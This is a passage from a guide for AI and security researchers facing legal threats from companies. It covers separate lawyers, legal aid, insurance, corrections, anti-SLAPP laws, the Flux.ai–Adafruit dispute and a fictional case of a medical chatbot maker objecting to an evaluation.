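A researcher needs a lawyer separate from the university's if the company names them personally, if anyone mentions a crime, or if the university wants a retraction that the researcher opposes. Students should get one early because universities often promise less protection to students than to employees. The two lawyers can still work together, and can sign an agreement that lets them share information while keeping it confidential.

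Hiring a lawyer may be enough to end the dispute. One lawyer in the study said that companies often dropped the matter once a lawyer appeared for the researcher. A company that expected the researcher to give in quickly now has to consider the cost of litigation. From then on, its lawyers also have to write to the researcher's lawyer instead of the researcher.

### Finding and paying for help

The Electronic Frontier Foundation advises security researchers and refers some to other lawyers. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has represented researchers who study social media platforms. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press runs a hotline for journalists. All three offer free help, but they have few lawyers and often choose cases that could set a useful precedent. A researcher with an ordinary contract dispute may get an hour of good advice and a list of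 other lawyers to contact.

Law-school clinics, where students work under experienced lawyers, are often a better choice for reviewing a paper before publication or drafting a reply. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic has long worked with security researchers. A Boston University clinic serves students there and at MIT, and its clients have included MIT researchers who found flaws in Voatz, a voting app, in 2020. Clinics may have little capacity in the summer, and few can take on a lawsuit that lasts five years.

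The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, announced in 2023 with initial money from Google, helps pay lawyers for people who face legal trouble over good-faith security research. Because the fund was set up for security work, someone who extracted private data from a chatbot has a good case for support, but someone who measured political bias may not. AI evaluators would benefit from a similar fund, though it would have a conflict of interest if it depended on donations from AI companies.

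Insurance may already cover part of the cost. Some home insurance policies cover defamation claims as an extra, but they commonly exclude professional work. Media liability insurance, which publishers and some nonprofits buy, is more likely to cover a published report. Many such policies count a demand letter as a claim, and the insurer can refuse to pay if the researcher reports it too late. The researcher should notify the insurer promptly, and before agreeing to anything, including a correction.

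Indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's legal costs or damages. Many universities indemnify employees for work within their jobs but exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a university may hesitate if a company alleges that a researcher knowingly breached its terms. A researcher who plans to send jailbreaks should ask before the study whether the policy covers the work and the students involved. A small nonprofit can ask its funder for a similar promise in the grant agreement.

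### Correcting, pausing, publishing or going public

If the company has found a real error, the researcher should correct it promptly, whatever the tone of the letter. A correction protects readers, and in many US states it can also reduce the damages a court awards. But withdrawing a whole paper over one wrong number leaves users without a true warning, and readers may assume that the rest was false too. A dated note that gives the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change avoids both problems.

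Pausing publication makes sense when checking a disputed fact will take a few days, or when the company needs time to fix a security hole. But if the pause has no end date, the company has little reason to settle the dispute, because the findings stay unpublished, as it wanted. To avoid this, the lawyers can agree in writing that neither side will publish or sue before a set date.

Publishing is the better choice when the facts are right and people need the warning. The researcher should first check every statement the company disputes, because an error looks reckless if the researcher ignored a specific objection to it. Researchers who publish can lose access. In October 2020 Facebook told Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University to shut down a browser extension through which volunteers shared the political advertisements they saw. They refused and kept working. Facebook closed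 their accounts in August 2021, saying that its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to. The commission publicly rejected that explanation, but that didn't restore the accounts.

A few researchers sue first, as Erik Johnson did with Proctorio. This lets them choose the court and the issue, but it also starts the expensive lawsuit that most people are trying to avoid.

Going public about the letter can embarrass a company into backing down, as Carrier IQ did, but it can also make a private settlement harder. SPARC International, which licenses a computer chip trademark, objected to the name of the electronics retailer SparkFun and asked for its domain name. SparkFun published the letter and invited readers' opinions, but soon had to remind them that real people worked on both sides and that threatening emails would not help. The two companies signed an agreement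 in April 2010 that let both names coexist.

Marking a letter "confidential" doesn't usually bind a recipient who never agreed to keep it secret. A lawyer should still check the letter before the recipient publishes it, since an existing contract may require confidentiality and the company may claim copyright in the text. Anyone who publishes the letter should remove home addresses and phone numbers.

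### Anti-SLAPP laws

An anti-SLAPP law lets a defendant ask a judge to throw out a suit over speech on a public issue before the case becomes expensive. California has one of the strongest. If a chatbot company sues there over a paper on dangerous doses, the researchers normally have 60 days after receiving the complaint to file a special motion, which generally stops the company from demanding their emails. They must first show that the claim arises from speech about a public issue. The company then has to show that it could win, with evidence if the researchers dispute the facts. If it can't, the judge dismisses the claim and the company pays the researchers' legal fees.

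That last rule makes lawyers more willing to defend someone with no money. It also helps before a suit is filed, because the researcher's lawyer can remind the company that it might have to pay both sides' legal fees. But the laws do not forbid demand letters.

More than 35 US states and the District of Columbia have anti-SLAPP laws, which vary greatly in strength. There is no general federal anti-SLAPP law, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply the special procedures in state laws. A company that can choose where to sue may therefore choose a court that won't apply them.

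Ontario and British Columbia have laws of this kind too. The United Kingdom's 2023 law covers only suits over speech about economic crime, such as fraud, so it wouldn't help someone criticizing a medical chatbot. A 2024 EU directive requires early dismissal of clearly unfounded claims and lets judges penalize whoever brought them. It applies to civil cases with a cross-border element, and member states had until May 7, 2026 to put it into national law.

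Contract and hacking claims can survive a motion under these laws because they concern how the researcher got the data as well as what they said about it. A judge might decide that sending 600 prompts by script was conduct rather than speech. In X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Judge Breyer treated collecting the posts as part of preparing the report, but another judge may not. Even if the law applies, a company with a signed contract and logs of a clear breach may have enough evidence to continue its suit. Linkletter's case in British Columbia went on for years after his motion mostly failed.

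The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, does not apply the state's anti-SLAPP law to federal claims, such as those under the CFAA and DMCA. Breyer also dismissed X's CFAA claim, but on ordinary grounds. A company that adds a weak federal claim to a defamation suit can therefore keep the case going for some months after the defamation claim fails, and may never owe the researcher's legal fees for the federal claim.

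### Flux.ai and Adafruit

Adafruit received a letter that combined these two kinds of claim at 10:38 p.m. on Friday, May 22, 2026. Adafruit, a New York company that sells electronics parts and runs a popular blog, had an unpublished article about Flux.ai (legal name Defy Gravity), which sells an AI tool for designing circuit boards. The letter came from Jonathan Lenzner, a former FBI chief of staff who is now a partner at the law firm Fenwick & West.

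Adafruit (2026) described the letter in a June 1 post. Flux's lawyers demanded that Adafruit not publish the article, which they said made false and potentially defamatory claims about Flux's intellectual property, commercial traction and user base. They also asserted claims under the CFAA. Adafruit replied that it had seen only information that Flux's own systems had made public through a server misconfiguration, and that it had followed the usual responsible disclosure process. It rejected Flux's assertions but stopped publishing anything on its blog while it considered what to do.

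The dispute was about a data exposure at an AI company, not a model evaluation. It still matters to evaluators because a tester who finds private data in a chatbot's replies could receive a similar letter.

Flux does not appear to have given a public account, and Adafruit did not publish the letter with its post, so outsiders know Flux's side only through Adafruit's summary. Adafruit's founder, Limor Fried, said she had written to Flux's chief executive, Matthias Wagner, before going public, and again the next day. She proposed a recorded conversation with questions from the community. Neither company is known to have announced a lawsuit or settlement since.

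The defamation claim was premature because a company can't win damages for an article that nobody outside the publisher has read, though sending a draft to other people could count as publication. A US court was also unlikely to block the article. Flux still had a legitimate reason to write to Adafruit, since the best time to dispute a number about its users was before publication. Adafruit's best response to the defamation claim would have been to ask which statements were false and what evidence showed it.

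The CFAA claim could survive even if every sentence in the article were true, because it would depend on how Adafruit reached the data. Opening a page that any visitor could load is fairly safe under the Ninth Circuit's hiQ decision. Altering web addresses to pull up other customers' files would be riskier, and so would continuing to download after realizing that Flux had exposed the data by mistake. In 2012 a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer over the collection of about 114,000 email addresses from an AT&T server that required no password. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it didn't decide whether the access was lawful.

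Adafruit's pause went further than Flux's demand as Adafruit described it. Holding back one article would have given the lawyers time to check it, and the rest of the blog covered unrelated subjects such as guitar amplifiers and programming tutorials. Closing everything drew attention to the dispute, including from people who had never heard of Flux. But Adafruit's post also publicly committed the company to an account of how it had obtained the information. If its logs showed anything different, Flux's lawyers would quote the post. Adafruit would have been safer saying only that it had received a letter and disagreed with it.

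### Company B's letter

Company B, a fictional maker of a medical chatbot, ignores the university team's reports for six weeks. On April 27, 2027, its lawyers answer the team's request for factual corrections with a letter to the graduate student who opened the account, copying the dean. They want an answer by five o'clock the next day.

The team had typed 540 ordinary questions into B's app by hand and used no jailbreaks. It reports in its draft that eight answers recommended more than the maximum safe dose.

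| What B alleges | How strong it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract, by automated queries and "unsolicited safety testing" | Partly plausible | Typing by hand breaks no ban on automation. The ban on safety testing may apply, but 540 questions caused B little or no loss. |
| A CFAA violation that cost $60,000 to investigate | Weak | The student used a valid account as other customers do, and B describes no technical harm. |
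| Circumvention under DMCA Section 1201 | Very weak | The team bypassed nothing. |
| Defamation, because two of the eight doses were correct | Worth checking | If B is right, the draft's number is false. |

B has good grounds to close the account for breach of contract, but its claim for damages is weak. Under Judge Breyer's reasoning in X's suit, B could not recover losses from customers leaving because of the paper.

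B's lawyers have now told the student to stop using the app, so nobody on the team should log in again, even to rerun the two disputed questions. Doing so could turn the weak CFAA claim into a strong one. The pharmacist can work from the saved replies instead.

The pharmacist finds that B is right about one answer, because the question described a heavier child and the dose was within the limit for that weight. The other answer was dangerous. The rate of dangerous answers therefore falls from 8 in 540 (1.5 percent) to 7 in 540 (1.3 percent). If the team gave the old figure to the health regulator it wrote to in March, it should send the regulator the new one too. US law generally protects honest reports to a regulator, including mistaken ones, but leaving a known error uncorrected would weaken that protection.

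B also demands that the team delete all the replies, name everyone who helped, and never publish. The team should refuse the demand never to publish. It must not delete the replies while B is threatening to sue, and unless there is a lawsuit, it generally has no duty to name anyone. It can promise to stay out of the app, since it has finished testing.

The student needs their own lawyer, because the account is in the student's name and the university could say it never approved the contract. On April 28 the student's lawyer and the university's lawyer send a joint reply. It corrects one answer, explains why the other stands, confirms that the team has kept its records, and asks B to identify any further errors by May 4.

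The team can publish Company C's results on April 29 as planned, since B has no say over them. The team holds B's results until May 6. A week is enough to check any new objection, and a longer wait would leave parents relying on the app without a warning.

Publishing the letter immediately would be a mistake, because B has pointed out an error and may make no further threats. If B repeats its threats after receiving the correction, the team has a better reason to publish the letter, though both lawyers should read it first. Either way, the paper should disclose that B disputed two answers before publication and was right about one.
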